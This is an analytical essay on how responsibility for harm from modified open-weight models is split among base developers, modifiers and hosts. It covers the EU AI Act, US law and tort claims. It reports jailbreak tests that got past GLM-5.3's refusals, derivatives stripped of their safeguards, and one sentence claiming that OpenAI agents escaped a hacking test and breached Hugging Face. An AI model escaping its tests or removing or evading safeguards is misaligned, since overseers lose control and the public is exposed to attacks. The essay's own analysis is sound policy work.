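At least 6,500 models on Hugging Face are labelled as having no safeguards. This is evidence that such models are available, but many may be experiments that hardly anyone uses. The count also omits unlabelled models and private copies.

Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another GLM-5.3 model stripped of its safeguards, from the same uploader, was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions to download it. The uploader said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models marketed for attacks also remained, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

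Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. It is not clear whether the ban covers a model that will help with anything, including those tasks. If Hugging Face acts only on a model's declared purpose, an uploader can keep the model online by giving it a vaguer name.

People who publish these models reply that an unrestricted model isn't made for crime. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into an "answering machine", and describes refusals as censorship. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, includes the same developer's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. It also quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who worries about free distribution but accepts that unrestricted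 models help security professionals investigate weaknesses.

Autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The attempt, which required sending the models large amounts of real attack data, failed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate.

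The incident is a good argument for letting defenders run capable models on their own computers. It is a weaker argument for publishing stripped derivatives, because Hugging Face used Z.AI's own release. The incident also shows that closed models can escape their developers' control. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities.

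The publishers can be blamed for carelessness even though, as they rightly say, removing refusals doesn't prove criminal intent. Anyone who releases such a model publicly can foresee that some users will be criminals. A modifier who needs the model for research could keep it private or share it only with colleagues. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted by 何, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control the model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

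There is much less public evidence of actual crimes. Axios mentions that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. An agent combines a model with other software, so this report alone doesn't establish that the attackers used a derivative stripped of its safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 before anyone modified it

To judge how much a modifier adds, an assessor needs to know how well the original safeguards worked. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had set up systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though only the training stays in the published weights.

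Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic for *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers conclude that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing closed model, but other testers found similar results.

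*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using public security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including those of Z.AI, the model's developer. They gave the model up to 48 hours per attack, and the quickest took 12 hours.

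A criminal could therefore have asked the unmodified model for the same help. Removing the refusals would have made the model more reliable for an attacker. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's stripped version complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. If simple techniques already worked at least 64% of the time, removing the refusals would raise the success rate by at most 36 percentage points. The two tests may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that the modifier adds much less here than in the pensioner's case.

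In the invented example, the base model adds 10 units of harm by itself, and the modifier's work raises the added harm to 90. If the base model's safeguards were so weak that it added 60 of the 90 units as released, the Shapley value would assign 75 units to the base developer and 15 to the modifier, compared with 50 and 40 before. Under a cut-off rule, the developer's share would rise from 10 units to 60, so even the narrowest boundary, the model as released, would include most of the harm.

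How much an attacker gains is a separate question from whether the model agrees to help. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. Software can retry with little effort, and ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are harder to exploit than others, so this figure overstates the chance of success in ten attempts on one difficult flaw.

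Other tests show limits. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against the Chrome browser, and none succeeded. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, repaired it after Epoch AI reported it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once. Irregular, the security research firm that ran the simulations, had never recorded a better result from an openly available model.

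All of these results measure ability. Researchers carried out the attacks in controlled conditions and nobody was robbed, so the results can't establish how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused.

GLM-5.3's marginal risk was probably highest soon after its release. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had already lost its lead in hacking to Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to CAISI. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's September assessment then ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. That lead may not have lasted long either. Ament and colleagues noted in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due within days, might be stronger at this kind of work. Once attackers had that alternative, withdrawing GLM-5.3 would have prevented less harm.

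Any account of the marginal effect of open-weight models should also include what defenders gained. According to Axios, Z.AI claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in Linux, which runs many of the world's servers. Z.AI chose which figures to publish, and they don't show how many of the flaws closed models would have found anyway, a comparison needed for benefits as well as harms.

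The uploader whose model Hugging Face removed probably added almost no risk, since similar files stayed online and the base model was easy to misuse, so the removal achieved little by itself. Removing every version stripped of its refusals might deter some casual users, but it would not affect people who got around the original model's refusals.

Z.AI could have done the most to reduce this risk before release, by strengthening refusals or removing some of the hacking knowledge, though either change would have made the model less useful to defenders. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for testing with security partners. After release, companies that run the model for customers can monitor what it does, but Epoch AI's experiment shows how hard that is, because a real attacker could also describe an attack as a security exercise.

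These conclusions don't necessarily apply to every language model whose refusals have been removed. If a base model reliably refuses to write scams and resists simple attempts to bypass its refusals, a modifier who removes them contributes far more. An investigator would have to test the base model before deciding what its modifier had added.

### GPT-4chan

The modifier supplied most of the harmful behaviour in an older case. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. The training data came from more than three million discussions on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's users convincingly.

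Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board more than 30,000 times without telling its users. This was actual use, with evidence of what the model had written and where, but it is hard to say how much harm the posts added to a board already full of similar ones. Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

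EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to remove. The released model could produce offensive text if a user prompted it to, but it had no particular tendency to sound like a 4chan user. Kilcher's fine-tuning data gave it that tendency. A measure based on how often the model produced offensive text without being prompted to would therefore assign most of the responsibility to Kilcher.

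Other measures give strange results. Dividing responsibility by compute would assign almost all of it to EleutherAI, which did nearly all of the training. Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. By that measure, the fine-tuning was an improvement, even though it also made the model much more abusive.

The basic Shapley calculation treats the base model and the fine-tuning as equally necessary, so it would divide the added harm in half. But by mid-2022 Kilcher could have used another open-weight model of a similar size, such as one of Meta's OPT models. Including one equally useful alternative in the calculation makes the modifier the only essential party, which raises the modifier's share to two thirds and leaves each base developer with a sixth. This reverses the earlier result, in which interchangeable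 modifiers gave one base developer most of the responsibility.

EleutherAI could have foreseen that someone would train its model on offensive text, but it could hardly have tested every dataset a modifier might choose. Filtering its own training data wouldn't have helped much, because Kilcher supplied new data. Withholding GPT-J probably wouldn't have prevented much, because other models were available. This case is closer to steel than to oil, because Kilcher's fine-tuning changed the nature of the product.

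Kilcher modified, deployed and used the model himself, and he could easily have prevented all the posts by not running the bots. An open letter organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University, and signed by hundreds of researchers, criticised him mainly for deploying the model this way. The signatories accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no reasonable justification for posting the output deceptively.

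An analyst could also give a Shapley share to the researchers who collected the 4chan discussions and published them as a dataset, because their work was necessary for this version of the model. But they had published the data for research, and Kilcher could have collected posts from the board directly, so they deserve little blame.

### Comparing the cases

Under most of the accounts, responsibility falls on the modifier for GPT-4chan but on the base developer for GLM-5.3, partly because that model's safeguards were so weak. Any fixed split of responsibility between base developers and modifiers would therefore be badly wrong in at least one of these cases.

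The accounts diverge most for image models. The base developer could foresee the misuse, the modifier supplied the victim's likeness, and the host could most easily have stopped the files from spreading. These findings concern different questions, so they are compatible and could justify requiring a base developer to test its model, penalising the maker of a harmful adapter and requiring the host to remove it. The evidence for acting is also strongest for image models, since people have already made and shared the images in large numbers.

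| | Image models adapted to real people | Stripped models and GLM-5.3 | GPT-4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Proven misuse, many attempts and wide availability | Wide availability and strong test results; little public proof of crimes with stripped versions | Proven use; uncertain amount of added harm |
| **Boundary** | Foreseeable for later base developers, so inside their assessment | Much of the risk is present in GLM-5.3 as released | General risk foreseeable, particular modification much less so |
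| **Share** | Roughly equal if both parties are necessary; varies with the measure | Mostly the base developer for GLM-5.3; more for the modifier if the original refusals work well | Mostly the modifier, except by compute |
| **Difference made** | Adapter can matter greatly to one victim; base models are partly replaceable | Base model matters most until rivals catch up; one more stripped copy adds little | Modifier matters most, since other base models were available |
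| **Ability to prevent** | Modifier and host; base developer can reduce the risk | Base developer before release; companies running the model afterwards | Modifier, by not deploying it; host could limit copies |
| **Do the accounts agree?** | No: they point to different parties | Mostly, on the base developer | Mostly, on the modifier |

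## Which duties do regulators place on developers and modifiers?

After a fraud, an investigator can test the base model and work out roughly what the modifier added. A regulator has to tell people their duties before they modify anything, so it needs a test they can apply to themselves. The European Union chose a test based on computing power, under which the modifier in the pensioner's case has no duties.

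### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under their own name, even free of charge. The Act acknowledges that people can fine-tune one model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when doing so makes them providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when it does.

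Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities, must also evaluate those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

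A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it doesn't.

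This fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces, because it is set as if the original model had only just qualified for its class. Suppose someone uses 10<sup>23</sup> operations to modify a model that took 3×10<sup>24</sup> to train. If the modifier knows the training figure, the threshold is 10<sup>24</sup>, and the modification is far below it. If the modifier doesn't know the figure, the threshold falls to about 3.3×10<sup>22</sup>, and the same work makes the modifier a provider. Base developers that keep their training figures secret therefore make it more likely that people who modify their models will have a provider's duties.

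A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Every provider must also produce a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, but a modifier's need to cover only the data used in the modification. Modifiers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

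### The rule applied to the invented example

Training the invented base model took 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to make it a general-purpose model but below the systemic-risk threshold. The modification used 3×10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 33,000 times less than a third of the base model's total (10<sup>24</sup>) and about 1,100 times less than the fallback threshold. Yet it raised expected harm from 20 to 100 units a year, which is most of the total increase.

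Lowering the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider would do little to prevent misuse. The modifier would have to describe the change, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data and perhaps appoint a representative. It could do all of this and still publish a model that writes scam messages for anyone who asks.

The base developer has no relevant duty either. Its model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so unless the European Commission designates the model, the developer doesn't have to assess what happens when someone removes the refusals. The host is outside the rules for general-purpose models because they bind only providers, as the Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's website remains its provider.

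If the base model had taken ten times as much computing power to train, or 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations, its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as removing refusals, and should include them in its assessment. The Commission also won't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk class just because the model has good safeguards. For the most powerful models, then, EU law comes fairly close to requiring base developers to assess foreseeable derivatives.

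### Why the threshold is simple and high

The Commission wanted a condition that many people could check easily. Computing power combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which the provider can usually estimate. The guidelines allow an error of 30%. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the related 10<sup>23</sup> test fairly straightforward. It adds that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. That is few enough for a regulator to supervise, unlike the millions of models on Hugging Face.

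The threshold is a fraction because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number would apply to light modifications of large models but not to thorough retraining of small ones. But a fraction also lets people who modify the largest models use a great deal of computation without passing the threshold. If the base model was trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a modifier can use up to 3.3×10<sup>25</sup>, over three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

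The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that smaller modifications are harmless. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In a separate set of answers, it presents this as a benefit because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation.

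Critics of the threshold also have a good case. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise businesses or work in them, warn that it may miss modifications that take little computation but substantially affect a model's risks. This limitation came up in the public consultation, and the EU's AI Office acknowledged it. They also doubt that modifiers can reliably estimate the figures needed to apply the threshold without help from the base developer.

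A lower compute threshold would be worse, though. The number of operations used in training doesn't indicate its purpose, so a threshold low enough to cover the modifier who removed a model's refusals would also cover the clinic that fine-tuned a model on patient notes, along with thousands of others who did nothing dangerous.

The Commission's one-third threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Removing refusals from the invented base model would probably not count as a significant change either, because it leaves the model's generality and capabilities much as they were, and the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities. The case for calling it significant would be stronger for a model that already has systemic risk, since removing its refusals lets more people use its dangerous abilities. Endal and colleagues cite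 two scholars who count changing a model's parameters to get past its refusals as a substantial modification. But the Commission's answers describe the one-third figure almost as a fixed requirement, so a modifier could understandably treat it as one.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications of a model count together. Four rounds of training with 3×10<sup>23</sup> operations each would total 1.2×10<sup>24</sup>, above the threshold in the invented example, although each round is well below it.

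When someone merges several models by blending their weights, the Commission adds up the computation that went into all of them to decide whether the result has systemic risk. When someone distills a model by training another on its outputs, the Commission counts the computation used to generate those outputs, unless they are publicly available, but not the computation used to train the original model. A distilled model can therefore have dangerous abilities from a much larger one even though the Commission counts little computation towards it.

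### What open-source developers don't have to do

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data.

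To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for any of this. A licence that permits only research, or that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, doesn't qualify. Many open-weight models therefore fall outside the exemption.

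Developers can take some precautions without losing the exemption. The Commission accepts identity checks on people who download a model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It also accepts licence terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. A developer can therefore ban fraud in its licence and keep the exemption, although such terms are hard to enforce.

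The exemption is justified on the grounds that open models support research and innovation and are already transparent. This is only partly convincing for safeguards, because the clinic can download all of the model's parameters without knowing whether its refusals will survive fine-tuning. The developer has to publish the model's limitations, which might include this one, but doesn't have to include a test of modified versions.

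Models with systemic risk don't qualify for these exemptions, however open their licences are. This limit is sensible, because publishing a very capable model's weights makes it easier to modify without making it less dangerous. The harder problem is that training capable models takes less compute over time. A model that needed 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations one year might need fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> a few years later, and would no longer be presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models, but it first has to identify the models that the threshold misses.

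### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

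The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on providers' models. These could help a company that builds on a base model and can't get the information it needs. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

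Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues note that it is unclear what this means for someone who substantially modifies one of these models now. The modifier might have duties immediately, while the company that trained the original has none yet.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission still bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has promised to revise them as technology and the market develop.

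### Rules based on what a model is for

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also contained a rule that does not depend on computing power. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the text, which prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

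This ban suits image models better than the one-third rule does because it covers even small modifications. Someone can use almost no computation to make an adapter that generates images of a colleague, and those images can do her serious harm.

However, the ban applies to AI systems, and the Commission's answers explain that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A website that undresses people in uploaded photographs is clearly a system, but an adapter file on a hosting platform may not be. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the ban also cover misuse of open-weight models, after finding that about one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in, or associated with, sexual deepfakes.

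Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they supply a system in the EU. Abuse detection works for an image generator on a company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that someone runs privately. The Commission could clarify in its guidelines how the ban applies to published weights. A consultation on the draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

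The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach through criminal law. Williams and colleagues describe an offence in the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 that covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Separate offences cover tools for making fake intimate images of people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published in October 2026, gives the police guidance on these offences.

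An offence based on what someone optimised a model to do puts responsibility on the modifier who optimised it. It does not cover the developer of a general image model that other people misuse, or a hobbyist whose derivative makes landscapes. This approach works because a model built to make child abuse images has no legitimate market, so the offence criminalises little harmless activity.

A similar law for language models would be much harder to write. The modifier in the pensioner's case could truthfully say that the model was optimised to answer everything, not for fraud. Prosecutors could use a purpose-based offence against someone who advertised a model for scams, but uploaders could avoid it by describing the model more vaguely.

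### American laws and bills

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have trained, or intend to train, a model with that much computation. The law therefore does not cover someone who downloads such a model and removes its refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount. It does not cover the base developer in the invented example either, since training that model took only about 1/33 of the threshold.

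Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which have the heaviest duties, must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Neither requirement makes developers test what other people could turn the model into.

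New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. This would have been an unusual definition of a derivative because it depended on the source of a model's abilities and set a fairly low cost threshold. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could ask whether a developer had tested modified versions of its model, but few modifiers will ever earn enough for the audit requirement to apply to them.

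California nearly adopted a more explicit division in 2024. SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible for a new model if fine-tuning a covered model took at least 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the derivative didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The operations threshold was 30% of the 10<sup>26</sup> that normally made a model covered, nearly the same fraction as in the EU. The main difference is that the bill expressly made the base developer answerable for smaller modifications, while the EU guidelines only imply this.

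Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The invented example illustrates his concern and also shows why it is hard to address. A law that covered every small specialised model would also cover many harmless ones.

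Congress was considering three main proposals in early December 2026, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article that month, reported that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability may not cover a scam message that a stripped model writes on request, because at least the fraudster intended it.

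All three proposals could reduce the harm done with derivatives if evaluators tested modified versions before release, and not only the model as released.

### Three options for policymakers

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to handle the risks from modification: regulate the modifiers, regulate the base developers, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and negligence law. Policymakers can combine them.

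Regulating modifiers would let authorities act directly against anyone who made a model more dangerous. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what was expected of them, and even a simple duty to register would let regulators see who was modifying models and why. But there are many modifiers, and compliance costs burden small ones most. Some might stop modifying models, while others might ignore the rules because they didn't expect enforcement. There may also be too few qualified people to prepare and check safety assessments for them all, which could lower the quality of the assessments.

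Regulating base developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. These companies usually have money and expertise, and several already test some kinds of modification. But many measures that policymakers might require, such as monitoring fine-tuning and vetting customers, don't work once the developer has published the weights. Developers might also respond by forbidding modification altogether. If the rules applied only to the company that trained a model, that company could set up a subsidiary to make modifications it wasn't allowed to make itself.

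Governments can introduce voluntary guidance quickly and use it to test requirements before making them compulsory. For example, it could advise modifiers to work only with models that come with technical documentation, and advise base developers to recommend tests for modified versions. The clinic would probably welcome this guidance, but the modifier who deliberately strips refusals would ignore it. Negligence law would reach that modifier only after somebody had been harmed and had proved who was at fault.

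Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and requiring base developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They would regulate modifiers only if these measures left unacceptable risks. In early 2025, they found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm caused by modified models. The evidence on image models has become much stronger and supports acting against the people who make abusive adapters, but it doesn't yet show that ordinary fine-tuning needs regulation.

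Their sketch of a rule for modifiers avoids the main weakness of the one-third rule. It would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. Modifiers would have duties if they intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or if they had other reason to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risks, such as a warning from the base developer or a large improvement in a dangerous area. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

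The table applies the different tests to people from the earlier cases.

| Modifier | More than a third of the training compute? | Covered by a rule on purpose? | Knowingly altered safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped the refusals in the pensioner's case | No | No, unless advertised for a banned use | Yes |
| Clinic that weakened refusals by accident | No | No | No |
| Maker of an adapter for fake nudes of a real person | No | Yes in aim, though the EU ban may not reach a bare file | Only if the base model had safeguards that the adapter removed |
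| Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan | No | No | No, because GPT-J had no refusals to remove |

Only the third test distinguishes the clinic from the modifier who removed the model's refusals, because it depends on what the modifier knew. That knowledge can't be inferred from computing power and would be harder to prove than a number of operations, but many modifiers who remove refusals say so in the file name.

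Even this test would not cover the pensioner's case if the law regulated only the most powerful base models, as Williams and colleagues assume it would. The invented base model is too small to fall under the EU's systemic-risk class or the state laws. Policymakers could extend the test to smaller models, but they would then regulate many modifications that add little to what fraudsters can already do.

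Enforcement would also be difficult, because a modifier known only by a username is unlikely to register. A registration duty could still help if hosts had to check that modifiers had registered. A platform that found a file advertised as having no refusals could ask the uploader for a registration number and remove the file if they didn't have one. It wouldn't need to test the model or judge what its maker intended.

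## Who would have to compensate the victims?

A host can delete the derivative and a regulator can fine its maker, but the pensioner has to sue to get her savings back. Suppose she lost $20,000 and sues the modifier, the host and the base developer in an American court for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She doesn't need a new statute to do this, because tort law already lets people sue for wrongs done to them, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out.

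### One claim, step by step

She first has to show that each defendant owed her a duty of care. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury, and she lost only money. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Until they do, the lack of physical injury weakens her case against all three defendants. It matters less in her case against the modifier if she can prove that the modifier knew about the fraud, because she could then sue it for taking part in a deliberate wrong.

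The host could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects American platforms from claims over content that other people publish on them. An uploaded model looks much like such content. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes how courts have narrowed this protection. In a case against Meta, a judge held that Section 230 covers decisions about publishing but not design choices such as beauty filters. A federal appeals court went further and treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, though appeals courts are split on this. The pensioner would therefore do better to complain that the host's search tool steered people towards stripped models than that the host stored one.

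The victim must also prove breach, meaning that a defendant was careless. Following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but the court still found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A base developer that doesn't test modified versions of its model therefore can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors don't either.

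The fraud victim would have difficulty naming a precaution the base developer could have taken to prevent her loss, since neither refusal training nor data filtering reliably prevents fraud with a modified model. Withholding the model might have worked, but a court would have to weigh that against the loss of harmless uses. The modifier and the host could each have taken an easy precaution, and the host has little excuse if somebody had already complained about the file.

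Ramakrishnan would let a jury find carelessness without further proof when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong. That would help people harmed by a model that misbehaves unprompted, but it would help the pensioner less, because a model stripped of its safeguards is doing what its modifier wanted when it writes a scam.

She must also prove causation in fact, usually by showing that she would have kept her money but for the defendant's conduct. With only the messages as evidence, she may be unable to show that the fraudster used this derivative, or any model at all. If she can, the defendants will reply that he could easily have downloaded a different stripped model. A court might reject that argument because he did in fact use this one. The argument is most plausible for the modifier of one derivative among thousands, and least plausible for the developer of the first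 base model capable enough for the fraud.

Liability also extends only to foreseeable harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer can't predict a model's particular outputs, so almost nobody would be liable if the law required foresight of the exact mechanism. It also mentions a possible solution, which is to ask whether the general class of harm was foreseeable. On that approach the pensioner should succeed against all three. Fraud with a stripped text model is about as predictable as the burning of the oil in *Finch*, even though nobody could have predicted this message to this woman.

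### Does a later crime break the chain?

The base developer's best defence is that two other people chose to do wrong after it published the model. A later act that relieves an earlier party of liability is called a superseding cause. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a later act is not a superseding cause if it falls within the risk the earlier party created. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by pointing out that a burglar took the goods.

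This step therefore depends heavily on the earlier finding of breach. If the developer was careless because its model's refusals were too easy to remove, their removal is what it should have guarded against. If it took every reasonable precaution, it is not liable for the crimes that followed. *Operational Agency* accepts that a user's malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but suggests that a developer who negligently built an easily exploited tool may still be liable for contributing to the harm.

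Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. But an operator can guard a plant for as long as it runs, while a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The comparison therefore works best for precautions the developer could have taken before release.

Hilbert argues that when someone removes the safeguards from a model running on the developer's servers, the developer should be less liable and deployers or users more liable. The shift should be smaller for an open-weight model, because the developer could foresee the removal when it chose to publish the weights. Hilbert also thinks adequate warnings could move responsibility for open models downstream. A warning in the model card might help the clinic, but the fraudster will ignore it and the pensioner will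 never read it.

Only the fraudster's decision stands between the modifier's act and the loss. The same is true of the host, although storing a model is less blameworthy than stripping its safeguards. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) reaches a similar ranking under criminal law for child sexual abuse images. When someone other than the original developer modifies an image model, it places liability mainly on the last modifier, because the original developer is further from the user who commits the crime. The pensioner's strongest claim is thus against the modifier, who is known only by a username.

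### Lawsuits so far

No court is known to have ordered the developer of an open-weight base model to compensate someone for harm done with a derivative. The closest pending case concerns sexual images of children. In March 2026, three plaintiffs sued xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) named only xAI companies as defendants. *LCHB Files Class Action OBO Minor Victims* (2026), an announcement by their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, says the plaintiffs alleged that xAI licensed Grok to third-party apps and produced images for the apps' customers on its own servers.

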